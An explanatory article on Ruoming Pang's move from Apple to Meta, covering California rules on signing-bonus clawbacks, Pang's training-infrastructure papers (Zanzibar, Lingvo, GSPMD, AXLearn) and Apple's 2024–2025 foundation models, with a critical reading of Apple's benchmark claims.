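- The worker can choose to receive the bonus at the end of the retention period instead, with nothing to repay.
- The retention period lasts no more than two years, and the amount owed shrinks in proportion to the time served, without interest.
- The worker chose to leave, or the employer dismissed them for misconduct.

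Under these rules, the engineer in the worked example could owe at most 17/24 of the $20 million bonus after seven months, or about $14.2 million. Pang joined Meta in 2025, so the new law did not cover his original contract. Meta could have asked for stricter terms, but it is not known whether it did. The new law would cover any signing bonus in a contract he made with OpenAI in 2026.

Unvested shares avoid the problem because the employee does not own them yet. If the employee resigns, the company keeps the shares and there is nothing to repay. The state's supreme court upheld an arrangement of this kind in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), in which a stockbroker had taken part of his pay in restricted shares and lost them by resigning before they vested. The two-year limit does not apply to unvested shares, and they can be worth far more than any bonus. In the worked example, the engineer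 who leaves after seven months gives up $157.5 million in shares, about eight times the whole signing bonus.

This makes leaving expensive, but a competitor can cover the cost. Meta raised signing bonuses for recruits who had to abandon start-up shares, and California law doesn't stop another company from doing the same for someone leaving Meta.

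## The systems papers: Pang's training software at Google and Apple

Pang's published papers are the best public evidence of what Meta was paying for. They describe a permissions system, a speech model and two frameworks for training AI models. He specialised in software that runs on thousands of machines and that many other engineers build on. All the results below come from the companies that built these systems.

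### Zanzibar, Lingvo and Conformer at Google

Zanzibar stores the permissions for Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services. When someone opens a shared document, Drive must wait for Zanzibar to check whether that person may see it. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that the system held trillions of permission lists and answered 95 percent of requests in less than 10 milliseconds. Over three years, it was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, equivalent to less than 16 minutes of downtime in total.

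The hard part is making sure that access checks don't rely on outdated permissions. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and Charlie then adds new text to it. A server on another continent with an old copy of the permissions could still let Bob read the new text. Zanzibar therefore attaches a time-stamped token to each new version of a document, and checks access to that version only against permissions at least as recent as the token. A nearby copy is usually recent enough, so most checks stay fast. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that most elements of the design come from earlier research, but they made them work together at this scale.

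Pang is the first of 14 authors on the Zanzibar paper. In computing, the first author has usually done the most work, so the paper is the best evidence of his own engineering, although it has nothing to do with AI.

Lingvo is closer to his later job. It is a framework, a set of ready-made parts and tools for building and training models, which Google wrote for a large group of speech and language researchers who shared one codebase. Researchers assemble a model from standard layers and keep each experiment's settings in a separate file so that colleagues can rerun it. The settings form a tree, with a model's settings containing those of each layer. *Lingvo* (Shen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) counts more than 20 papers that used the framework in two years. Pang is 21st of the paper's 91 authors, and it credits two other engineers with the initial design of the settings system.

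Google researchers used Lingvo to build Conformer, a speech-recognition model. Transformers, the standard design for language models, use attention to compare each moment of a recording with every other moment, which captures long-range context. Convolutions process only a short window of sound at a time, so they are better than attention at capturing fine detail but weaker on long-range context. Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020) combined the two in *Conformer* by putting a convolution after the attention step in every block of the model.

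Pang and his coauthors tested Conformer on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded English speech. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Combined with a separate language model, Conformer scored 1.9 percent on the easier recordings and 3.9 percent on the harder ones. The best earlier transformer of this type had scored 2.0 and 4.6 percent with more parameters. Pang is the last of the 11 authors, a place that often goes to the senior person who supervised the work.

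Some of Pang's earlier co-authors also worked at Apple. Chung-Cheng Chiu worked on Lingvo, Conformer and later AXLearn. A Zhifeng Chen co-wrote the Zanzibar and Lingvo papers, and he is almost certainly the engineer who took over the AFM team in July 2025. If so, Apple replaced Pang with someone with much of the same background.

### Why Apple wrote its own training software

Apple started AXLearn in late 2021, a few months after Pang arrived. *AXLearn* (Lee, Gunter and colleagues, 2025) describes two aims besides speed and scale. The first was modularity, meaning that an engineer can change one part of a model with very little new code. The second was independence from any one chip maker, because any company's chips can run short or rise in price. AXLearn runs on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, in rented data centres and on Apple's own servers.

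The team began with PyTorch, a framework that came from Meta. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the software has to split it across many, and in PyTorch, changing the split often meant rewriting the model's layers. In late 2021 Google published GSPMD, an extension of its XLA compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and GSPMD also works out how to divide the model and when the chips need to exchange data. Apple rebuilt AXLearn on XLA and on JAX, Google's framework for writing programs that XLA can compile. Pang and Chen both co-wrote the GSPMD paper, so Apple was adopting technology that Pang had helped develop at Google.

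This was a gamble because JAX and XLA at first supported only Google's TPUs. Lee and colleagues expected other chip makers to adapt their products to the compiler, and the software now works on GPUs and Trainium too.

With AXLearn, an engineer can specify how to split a model across chips in a few lines of settings. For example, eight chips might be arranged as four pairs. Each pair works on different training examples and stores a share of the parameters, and the two chips in a pair divide up each large multiplication. A short list of rules adapts the same model to different hardware. Nvidia's H100 GPUs have fast connections within a machine of eight but slower ones between machines, so AXLearn's example rule keeps the divided multiplications inside one machine. Google's v5e TPUs have fast connections among up to 256 chips, so the rule for them spreads the parameters over all 256.

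The compiler does not always produce fast enough code, so for attention, AXLearn substitutes code that specialists have tuned for each type of chip.

### How ten lines change a thousand experiments

AXLearn depends on strict encapsulation, meaning each module hides its internal details from the rest of the program. A layer that contains another layer relies only on the inner layer's inputs and outputs, often just their sizes. Many other frameworks use subtyping, in which an engineer creates a new layer type that inherits an existing type's code and overrides part of it.

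Lee and colleagues use a mixture-of-experts layer to compare the two approaches. Each block of an ordinary transformer has one feed-forward network, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without a matching increase in the arithmetic per token.

In the documentation for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, the change takes about four lines. But the surrounding layer creates the feed-forward network in its own code, so the engineer also needs a new type of that layer, then a new type of whatever contains it, and so on up to the whole model. Lee and colleagues compared DeepSpeed's versions of one model, QwenV2, with and without experts, and counted more than 200 lines of changes, excluding the expert layer itself.

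AXLearn keeps the settings for an experiment in a tree, much as Lingvo did. A snippet of about 10 lines replaces the settings for every feed-forward network in the tree with those for an expert layer, carrying over shared values and leaving the layers above unchanged. Apple used this snippet in more than 1,000 experiment configurations. Lee and colleagues estimate that Apple would have had to change over 4,000 lines under DeepSpeed's approach.

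They call their measure of modularity LoC-complexity, after "lines of code". It describes how the number of changed lines grows with the number of modules in the system, *N*. O(*N*) means the number grows at most in proportion to *N*, and O(1) means it stays below a fixed limit however large the system gets. If a feature has *M* variants and each one needs changes in every module, the growth is O(*NM*).

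The 4,000 lines come from 20 versions of a model with about 200 changes each. With 40 versions, the total would be 8,000 lines, but AXLearn's snippet would still be about 10.

The table gives the estimates for mixture of experts and for rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating the numbers that represent it. Megatron-LM is Nvidia's framework, and Praxis and MaxText are Google's. The line counts cover only changes to existing modules, which excludes AXLearn's snippet, so AXLearn's count is zero.

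| Framework | RoPE: growth | RoPE: lines | Experts: growth | Experts: lines |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| DeepSpeed | O(*NM*) | 320 | O(*NM*) | 4,000 |
| Megatron-LM | O(*NM*) | 400 | O(*N*) | 20 |
| MaxText | O(*NM*) | 200 | O(*NM*) | 300 |
| Praxis | O(*NM*) | 300 | O(*M*) | 5 |
| AXLearn | O(1) | 0 | O(1) | 0 |

AXLearn's designers invented this measure and chose the features to test, and the measure favors what they built AXLearn to do. The comparison with DeepSpeed also makes AXLearn look best. Adding mixture of experts requires changing only 5 lines in Praxis and 20 in Megatron-LM, which is little work. The DeepSpeed code in the comparison comes from its folder for running finished models, so it is an imperfect guide to training software. The line counts are also rough, because the July 2025 paper gives Megatron-LM's RoPE total as about 300 in the text and 400 in the table.

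Apple also ran into a problem that line counts don't measure. When many experiments share code, a change for one can alter another unnoticed, and ordinary tests may not catch it. Apple's engineers now save a readable copy of the full settings for important experiments, so that reviewers can see every value a change affects. The case for modularity is still convincing because Apple had hundreds of engineers trying out different models and reused the snippet at that scale, but the exact ratio of 4,000 lines to 10 deserves less weight.

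### Speed on three kinds of chip

Easily changed software would be of little use if it trained models slowly. Lee and colleagues compared AXLearn with other frameworks by training Meta's Llama 2 models. They report model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × maximum operations per second per chip)

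Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 420 billion operations per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. At 456,000 tokens per second, AXLearn therefore performs about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The 512 H100 GPUs in the test can perform at most about 5.1 × 10¹⁷, so utilization is about 38 percent. The reported figure is 40 percent, probably because it includes the arithmetic for attention, which the six-operation rule leaves out.

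These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Chips | Framework | MFU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 512 Nvidia H100 | PyTorch FSDP | 34.7% | 396,000 |
| 512 Nvidia H100 | MaxText | 39.1% | 446,000 |
| 512 Nvidia H100 | AXLearn | 40.0% | 456,000 |
| 512 Nvidia H100 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia's figures) | 50.7% | 578,000 |
| 512 Google TPU v5p | MaxText | 64.4% | 341,000 |
| 512 Google TPU v5p | AXLearn | 68.0% | 360,000 |
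| 1,024 Amazon Trainium2 | AXLearn | 25.0% | 374,000 |

AXLearn did best on TPUs, where it was about 6 percent faster than Google's MaxText. On H100s it narrowly beat MaxText, but Megatron-LM was 27 percent faster. That comparison was not quite fair, because Nvidia had measured Megatron-LM on its own machines. When Apple's team later ran both systems on the same hardware, Megatron-LM's utilization fell to 47.2 percent, still clearly ahead of AXLearn's. Only AXLearn was tested on Trainium, so the result shows that it works on Amazon's chips but not that it uses them well.

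Apple was less candid in a later talk at the MLSys conference, *AXLearn*. The Apple engineer Xiyou Zhou (2026) claimed that the software "matches or exceeds" the state of the art on every type of chip. His table left out Megatron-LM's H100 results but included a test on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, in which Megatron-LM took 4.1 seconds per training step and AXLearn took 4.3. AXLearn is competitive on Nvidia's chips, but a company that used only those chips would have had reason to prefer Nvidia's software.

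AXLearn also stays efficient on very large jobs. When the team increased the number of TPUs training a 150-billion-parameter model from 8,192 to 32,768, utilization fell only from 40.6 to 37.6 percent, so four times as many chips did about 3.7 times as much useful work. Few engineers have experience with training jobs this large.

The team found it could also reuse much of AXLearn to run finished models. With the 70-billion-parameter model on TPUs, AXLearn produced 1.6 times as many tokens per second as the popular program vLLM. But vLLM's support for TPUs was still experimental, and Zhou presents the test as a feasibility check, not a contest.

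### Recovering from failures

According to Zhou, a job on 32,768 chips has a hardware failure every few hours, and one failed chip can stall all the others because the chips exchange results at every step.

AXLearn regularly saves checkpoints in the background so that training can continue. Each checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters and the other values AXLearn needs to resume training. A monitoring program measures how long each step takes and how busy the chips are. If something looks wrong, it can restart a machine, alert an engineer or save information for debugging. Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results, so AXLearn can also repeat a calculation or a data transfer at intervals and compare the results.

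When hardware fails, the software replaces the affected group of chips with a spare group that Apple keeps in the same cluster. The spares run less urgent jobs until they are needed. Large jobs usually hold several copies of the model, so the new chips can get the parameters from a healthy copy over the fast internal network instead of waiting for remote storage.

Lee and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that these methods had cut the restart time for a 32,768-chip job "from hours to less than ten minutes". Zhou's more detailed breakdown of one failure is less impressive. Swapping in the spare chips took four minutes, restoring the checkpoint took nine, and repeating the work done since that checkpoint took another eight. The job lost 21 minutes in total, or about 11,500 chip-hours. A loss like that every four hours would waste almost 9 percent of the available time, so even small improvements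 in recovery are worth a lot of money.

### AXLearn in use at Apple

AXLearn grew from a project for a handful of developers into software that hundreds of Apple engineers used to train models. Lee and colleagues report that it supported more than 10,000 experiments at a time, on tens of clusters of chips. Models trained with it run features with more than a billion users, and Zhou confirms that these models include the ones behind Apple Intelligence.

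The growth left Apple short of TPUs, and jobs that were bound to fail occupied many of those it had. For instance, engineers might discover that a model needed too much memory only after it had taken over a large group of chips. AXLearn now lets engineers compile the full program on an ordinary computer first, which reveals many such errors without using any TPUs. Failures in rented data centres were harder to deal with, because Apple could not inspect the equipment itself. Its engineers had to work through many of them with Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

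### Who wrote AXLearn

Mark Lee and colleagues posted the first version of the *AXLearn* paper on 7 July 2025, the day the news of Pang's move broke. Lee is the first of its 37 authors, and Tom Gunter, Chang Lan, John Peebles, Hanzhi Zhou and Kelvin Zou are "core authors". Pang is last, as corresponding author. The version in the MLSys proceedings (Lee, Lan et al., 2026) has 39 authors. Lan joins Lee as a first author, and Pang is still last.

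This fits a manager who set the direction and was responsible for the result while others did most of the detailed design. Given his work on GSPMD and Lingvo, Pang probably strongly influenced the choice of compiler and the tree of settings, but the papers do not credit either decision to him. Meta hired several members of the group that built AXLearn, including Lee and Gunter, and would have gained more from them together than from Pang alone.

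The paper also conflicts with the claim by 36Kr's unnamed source that Apple released AI research only if it shipped in a product. AXLearn is an internal tool, and Apple published its code in 2023, about two years before Pang left, so either the rule had exceptions or the source overstated it.

### What Pang could take with him

Apple publishes AXLearn's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies use and change it for free, so Meta did not need to hire anyone to get it. Apple's guide to the code, *The AXLearn Library for Deep Learning*, covers how to set up models and run them on public clouds. AXLearn is built on JAX, which is also public. In *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX*, Iyer and Kilaru (2025) name Anthropic and xAI alongside Apple as companies that build their models with JAX.

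The public code does not include everything Apple needs to train a model. Lee and colleagues declined to disclose the scale of Apple's internal designs and settings, and Apple has not released the full record of its experiments. Those records, Apple's private training data and the parameters of its unreleased models belong to the company, so Pang could not lawfully copy them for Meta. He also could not take Apple's chip clusters or the hundreds of engineers who already knew how to use the software.

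Pang could take his experience to Meta. Someone who has overseen thousands of training runs knows which promising designs failed, how to spot a bad run early and which problems are worth a month of an engineer's time. The paper includes some of this knowledge, such as the advice to compile programs before using scarce chips, but much of it is hard to write down. There is no clear line between this kind of judgment and a trade secret, because Pang would remember the results of Apple's failed experiments even if he never took a file.

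This experience was probably more useful to Meta than the software. Pang worked on AI infrastructure at Meta, where engineers mostly use PyTorch. Switching to AXLearn would have required them to rewrite a lot of code, but they could still use his knowledge of how to organize training across thousands of unreliable chips.

Apple kept working with AXLearn. In December 2025, *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described a new Apple system for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, software checks them and training makes the successful ones more likely. The system uses AXLearn to generate the answers and update the model. In one test, it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems by 12.8 percent in under 13 hours on 1,024 TPUs. A footnote lists Pang and six other contributors who had left Apple by then, including Zou and Hanzhi Zhou from AXLearn's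 core group. They contributed before leaving, so the paper cannot show how well the remaining engineers managed without them.

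## The model reports: what Pang's team built for Apple Intelligence

Pang's team built two generations of AFM models, which Apple described in technical reports in July 2024 and July 2025. The small model for phones did well against others of its size. The server model trailed the leading models of 2025, and on standard tests it also trailed Llama 4 Scout, one of the models that had disappointed Meta. Apple ran nearly all of these tests itself.

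### The first generation, 2024

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang et al., 2024) describes the models behind the first version of Apple Intelligence. Pang is the fourth author. The report's list of contributors names him as "overall lead" for the foundation models, with Tom Gunter leading pre-training and Zirui Wang leading post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions. The list is first-hand evidence for the role that the press attributed to Pang a year later.

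The on-device model had 26 layers and about 2.7 billion parameters, which Apple rounds to 3 billion. Apple did not publish the size of the server model. The team trained the server model from scratch on 6.3 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of Google's TPU v4 chips. They then trained it on another trillion tokens with a larger share of code and mathematics, and on 100 billion tokens of longer texts.

The on-device model started as a larger one. The team trained a model with 6.4 billion parameters and pruned it, cutting out the parts of its feed-forward networks that mattered least. It then trained the smaller model on 6.3 trillion tokens with distillation. Apple's version of distillation used only the teacher's first choice for each token, not its full set of probabilities. The teacher's choice counted for 90 percent of the target and the real next token for 10 percent. If a text continued with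 "train" but the teacher's first choice was "bus", the student's error was:

error = −0.9 × ln p(bus) − 0.1 × ln p(train)

Here p is the student's probability for each word. When the teacher's choice matches the text, the formula reduces to the ordinary pre-training error.

Apple tested pruning and distillation on models with 3 billion parameters, using an early version of its data. It measured the results with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

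| Method | Training cost | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| From scratch | 1.5× | 34.6% |
| Pruning only | 1× | 42.9% |
| Distillation only | 1× | 44.9% |
| Pruning and distillation | 1× | 49.3% |
| From scratch | 5× | 45.4% |

The combination beat a model that had used five times as much computing. That comparison seems to include only the small model's own training, so a company that has to build the larger models first saves less, though Apple needed a large model for its servers anyway.

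In post-training, the team trained both models on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. They trained a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, used it to score several answers to each prompt, and compared each score with the average of the others. If four answers score 1, 3, 5 and 7, the best is 4 points above the average of the other three and the worst is 4 points below, so training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The team also trained the on-device model on more than a million answers that the reward model had selected from the output of a "committee" of their best models.

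### One small model for many features

A phone has no room for a separate language model for each feature. Apple therefore kept one model in memory and specialised it with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that the phone can load and swap as needed.

An adapter adds a correction to the model's parameters without changing the parameters themselves. A full correction to a table of 3,072 by 3,072 parameters, a size the on-device model used, would need 9.4 million numbers. Apple's usual adapters produce the correction by multiplying two thin tables, one 3,072 by 16 and the other 16 by 3,072. Together these hold about 98,000 numbers, roughly 1 percent as many. The adapter for a whole feature takes up tens of megabytes.

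Summaries show why the adapters were necessary. The on-device model could summarise well in general, but it did not reliably follow the rules Apple's designers had set for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. It also tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a message instead of summarising it. The server model didn't have this problem, so the team used it to write example summaries, discarded most of them with automatic filters and trained the adapter on the rest.

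Apple's own graders then rated the results on five points, including accuracy and readability. A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five. Apple reports that its model with the adapter did better overall than Phi-3-mini, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from Microsoft, Google and Meta. The test is useful because it resembles the real task, but the other models had no adapter trained on Apple's rules. Apple (2024) also acknowledged that summaries sometimes dropped "important nuance".

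To save memory, Apple stored the on-device model's parameters in an average of 3.7 bits each. Most used 4 bits, which allows 16 possible values, and those in some layers used only 2. This lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 91.3 percent of the original. The team then trained a further adapter, which raised the score to 96 percent of the original. On an iPhone 15 Pro, the model could generate 30 tokens per second.

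In a general comparison, Apple had people judge pairs of anonymous answers to 1,393 prompts. The on-device model won 47.7 percent of its comparisons with Phi-3-mini and lost 28.1 percent, although it was a quarter smaller. The server model won 51.5 percent against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and lost 21.1 percent. But the on-device model lost more often than it won against one of its five rivals, and the server model did against two of its five, so Apple's summary that graders preferred its models to the competition is too broad.

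### How the 2025 on-device model reuses its memory

Apple (2025) published the second report just after the news of Pang's move, but it covers models announced in June, so the team built them while he was in charge.

The new on-device model still had about 3 billion parameters. The main change was to its key-value cache. In each layer, attention turns every token into a "key" and a "value", which are lists of numbers. The model compares a new token with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then uses their values. The phone stores the keys and values in the cache so it doesn't have to calculate them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, note that the chip has to read this cache again for every token the model generates. With long texts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model.

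Apple's new model calculates keys and values only in the first 62.5 percent of its layers. The remaining layers reuse the keys and values from the last layer of that first group. Apple has not published the number of layers, but if there were 32, layers 21 to 32 would reuse the keys and values of layer 20, and the phone would store 20 sets instead of 32.

The memory this saves depends on the length of the text. The size of the cache in bytes is:

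2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values, and "heads" are parts of the attention step that work in parallel. The 2024 model had 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, and the 2025 models store each number in one byte. With these figures, storing the keys and values for a text of 4,096 tokens would take 268 megabytes with 32 layers and 168 megabytes with 20.

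The design also shortens the wait for the first word. Before the model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt and store its keys and values. Layers 21 to 32 store none of their own, so only the prompt's last token has to go through them, to produce the first token of the answer. Apple puts this saving at about 37.5 percent too, which would cut a wait of 0.8 seconds to 0.5. The rest of the answer speeds up less, because each new token still passes through every layer.

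In this design, the last 12 layers cannot form their own keys and values, which may limit the information they can retrieve from the text. Apple did not publish a comparison of the model with and without sharing, so the effect on quality is unknown.

### Storing each parameter in 2 bits

Apple also cut the on-device model's storage from 3.7 bits per parameter to 2, so each parameter can take only four values. Three billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits. In practice the model takes up slightly more, because Apple kept 4 bits per parameter for the table that represents the model's vocabulary.

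Rounding a finished model this roughly would do a lot of damage. Apple instead used quantization-aware training, in which the model practises with rounded parameters. The software keeps a precise copy of each parameter, *W*, but makes its predictions with a rounded one:

rounded value = *s* × (clamp(round(*W* ÷ *s* + *z*), −2, 1) − *z*)

*s* sets the distance between the four values, *z* shifts them, and "clamp" replaces any result below −2 with −2 and any result above 1 with 1. If *z* is −0.5, the four values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times *s*. Apple found that training was smoother with this balanced set than with −2, −1, 0 and 1.

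For example, if *s* is 0.02, the possible values are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, and a parameter of 0.017 becomes 0.01. An unusually large parameter of 0.2 becomes 0.03, which is a big error, but stretching the range to fit it would be worse. The four values would then be about −0.2, −0.067, 0.067 and 0.2, so the ordinary parameter of 0.017 would become 0.067, about four times its original size. Apple therefore lets the model learn the best range for each table of parameters during training.

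Rounding also complicates training, which depends on knowing how a slight change in a parameter would affect the error. A slight change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the software ignores the rounding when it calculates adjustments. It applies them to the precise copy, and once the adjustments add up to a large enough change, the rounded value moves to the next step.

Compression still reduced quality. The on-device model's MMLU score fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 85.1 to 82.3. In the June announcement, Apple reported a 1.5 percent improvement on MMLU after compression. The July figures are more reliable because they include the scores before and after compression, and because compression is more likely to lower a score than raise it.

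### Experts and parallel tracks in the server model

The server model combined two ways of running a large model efficiently. One was mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Apple put experts in every other layer.

The other was new. In the usual method, the chips split each large multiplication and must wait for each other to combine their results twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward network. A model with 48 layers needs 96 of these synchronisations per pass.

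Apple divided the model into smaller transformers, which it calls tracks, that run side by side. Every token goes through all the tracks. Each track works through a block of layers on its own, and only then do the chips add up the results and pass the total to every track for the next block. With blocks of four layers, a 48-layer model needs 12 synchronisations instead of 96, a reduction of 87.5 percent. For *L* layers in blocks of *D*, the share saved is:

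1 − (*L* ÷ *D*) ÷ 2*L* = 1 − 1 ÷ 2*D*

Blocks of eight layers would save 93.75 percent. Longer blocks mean less waiting, but the tracks also go longer without exchanging information. Apple's report gives four-layer blocks as an example and doesn't say how many layers the server model has.

Apple claimed in the report that tracks did not compromise quality, but it published the evidence only later. *Parallel Track Transformers* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with eight-track versions. Pang is the last author, and according to a footnote he did the work while at Apple. At the largest size tested, 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, the eight-track version with blocks of four layers scored 60.2 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.0 for the ordinary version, but 53.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 52.3.

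Quality fell more in small models. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 56.0 percent on MMLU without tracks, 51.4 percent with blocks of four and 36.0 percent with blocks of eight. The results for the larger models are good enough to justify the design, but the claim "without compromising quality" holds only if the blocks are short enough for the model's size.

Speed also improved by much less than 87.5 percent, because chips spend only part of their time waiting for each other. On eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, tracks cut the time to the first token by 15 to 30 percent and the time for each later token by 2 to 12 percent. Tokens per second rose by up to 31.9 percent when the server handled many requests at once, but fell in some tests with long answers. Apple runs its servers on its own chips, so the savings there could differ.

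Two further changes reduced memory use. In three of every four layers, the server model's attention covers only a window of 4,096 tokens, while the fourth covers the whole text. For a text of 65,536 tokens, about the longest in training, this shrinks the key-value cache by about 70 percent. Apple also compressed the parameters with a format that graphics chips use for image textures, which its GPUs have dedicated circuits to unpack. The format packs 36 parameters into 128 bits, and Apple stores an extra 16-bit number with each group, for a total of 4 bits per parameter. Compression lowered the server model's MMLU score only slightly, from 80.0 to 79.2, and its IFEval score rose by about a point.

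### How Apple trained the 2025 models

The team trained the server model on 13.4 trillion tokens, about twice as many as in the main stage of training the 2024 model. The team used AXLearn on 8,192 of Google's newer TPU v5p chips, in four groups of 2,048. Apple reports 93 percent "good output", meaning that hardware failures and other interruptions wasted about 7 percent of the run.

For the on-device model, Apple found a cheaper way to get a teacher. In 2024 it had distilled from a larger model throughout the main stage of training. This time the work had three steps:

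1. The team trained an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens.
2. It turned this model into a larger teacher by giving every second layer 64 experts, and trained the teacher on another trillion tokens of high-quality text. In this method, called sparse upcycling, the experts normally start as copies of the existing feed-forward network and become different from each other as training continues.
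3. It went back to the small model and repeated only the last 10 percent of its training, about 1.4 trillion tokens, with distillation from the new teacher.

The teacher already had most of the small model's capabilities, so it needed far less training than a new model would have. Apple says this cut the cost of training the teacher by 90 percent and made pruning unnecessary. It also reports that the small model improved, but does not give side-by-side scores for the old and new methods.

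Both models could now also understand images. The team collected more than 10 billion pairs of images and captions from the web and used its own captioning model to write better descriptions for many of the images. Later in training, it raised the share of text in languages other than English from 8 to 30 percent.

Apple also rebuilt its reinforcement learning system. One set of chips generated and scored answers while another updated the model, so neither had to wait for the other. The team reports results similar to the earlier system's with 37.5 percent fewer chips and 75 percent less computing time. For mathematics, a program checked each answer against the correct one, which is more dependable than a reward model's prediction of what people would prefer.

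Most of these changes made the models more efficient to train or run. That suits Apple, which puts a model on every new phone and pays for the servers itself, and it fits Pang's background in large computing systems.

### Scores against other models

Apple compared its 2025 models with open models from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama), and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It used three benchmarks: MMLU, a multilingual version called MMMLU, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The scores are percentages. For Scout and Qwen-3-235B, the size in brackets is the number of parameters used for each token.

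| Model | Parameters | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Apple on-device** | about 3 billion | 67.85 | 60.60 | 74.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3 billion | 66.37 | 56.53 | 64.80 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 4 billion | 75.10 | 66.52 | 82.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 62.81 | 56.71 | 74.74 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 4 billion (effective) | 57.84 | 50.93 | 77.77 |
| **Apple server** | undisclosed | 80.20 | 74.60 | 87.09 |
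| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion (17 billion) | 84.88 | 80.24 | 90.34 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 235 billion (22 billion) | 87.52 | 82.95 | 92.00 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 85.70 | 84.00 | 90.30 |

The on-device model beat Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on all three tests, although its lead over Gemma in mathematics was negligible. It lost clearly to Qwen-3-4B, which is about a third larger. Apple wrote that its model beat Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, but the company's table shows that Apple's model lost by almost 3 points.

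These scores are for the uncompressed model. The compressed version that runs on a phone scores 64.4 on MMLU, below the uncompressed Qwen-2.5-3B. Qwen would probably lose some points at 2 bits too, so the fairest comparison would compress both models, which the table does not do.

Apple's server model came last in its group on every test. It scored 3 to 6 points below Scout, a model Apple called comparable in size. Apple wrote that its model lagged "slightly," but a gap of that size is not trivial.

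The server model did better when people judged its answers. Apple reports that the model compared "favorably" with Scout on text but trailed Qwen-3-235B and GPT-4o. On questions about images, it beat Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-VL-32B while using less than half the computing, but lost to Scout and GPT-4o. The on-device model did well against Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3n on text, and was "competitive" with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B.

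*Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, gives some of the percentages behind these verdicts. The on-device model won more than half of its image comparisons with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B and lost 27 percent. The server model won 25.8 percent of its comparisons with "Qwen3-23B", almost certainly a slip for Qwen-3-235B, and lost 23.7 percent. That is practically a tie, but Apple's July report puts its model behind. The article probably used the charts from June, which Apple later replaced.

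People's judgements are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, but they are imprecise. When Apple checked the ratings it used in training, its graders disagreed on 20 to 30 percent of them and had the most trouble with subjective or difficult prompts. Small differences between two models in human evaluations therefore mean little.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, provide the one outside check on the server model, which they tested on Apple's servers between December 2025 and early March 2026. When they gave it five example questions first, its MMLU score was noticeably lower than Apple's figures. When they asked it to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 results. The second method is closer to Apple's 2025 method, because OpenAI's Simple-Evals software, which Apple used, also prompts models to reason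 step by step.

The outside result makes it unlikely that Apple greatly exaggerated its scores. It also confirms that Apple's model trailed the leaders. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 16.7 to 22.8 percent ahead, and the gap was wider on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. Apple's model sometimes reasoned endlessly about physics, chemistry and engineering questions without reaching an answer.

### From the models to features and apps

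The on-device model and its adapters produced the short summaries of notifications and messages. Apple says it also trained its models to prioritise notifications, which is what the Priority Notifications feature does. Genmoji needs an image model. Apple mentioned in 2024 that its wider family of models included one, but neither technical report describes how it worked. The reports are therefore evidence of what Pang's team did for summaries and writing tools, but contain little about its part in Genmoji.

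Dittmar and colleagues also checked which features used the server. They tested macOS 15.4, a version from before the 2025 models.

| Ran on the device | Used the server |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, rewriting and changing the tone of a text | Summaries, key points, lists and tables in the writing tools |
| Automatic previews of emails | Full email summaries and suggested replies |
| Genmoji and other image generation | Writing changes that the user describes |

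The server model's quality therefore affected many ordinary features. Summaries of long emails, for example, came from this model, which compared less well with its competitors than Apple's on-device model did.

The Foundation Models framework, which Apple opened to outside developers in June 2025, gives them free access to the on-device model but not the server model. Its most practical feature is guided generation. For example, a developer whose travel app needs a list of restaurants, each with a name and a price range, can describe that structure in Swift, Apple's programming language. As the model writes, the software rules out any token that would break the structure, so the app never receives a malformed answer. The list can still include restaurants that don't exist, because the method controls only the answer's form.

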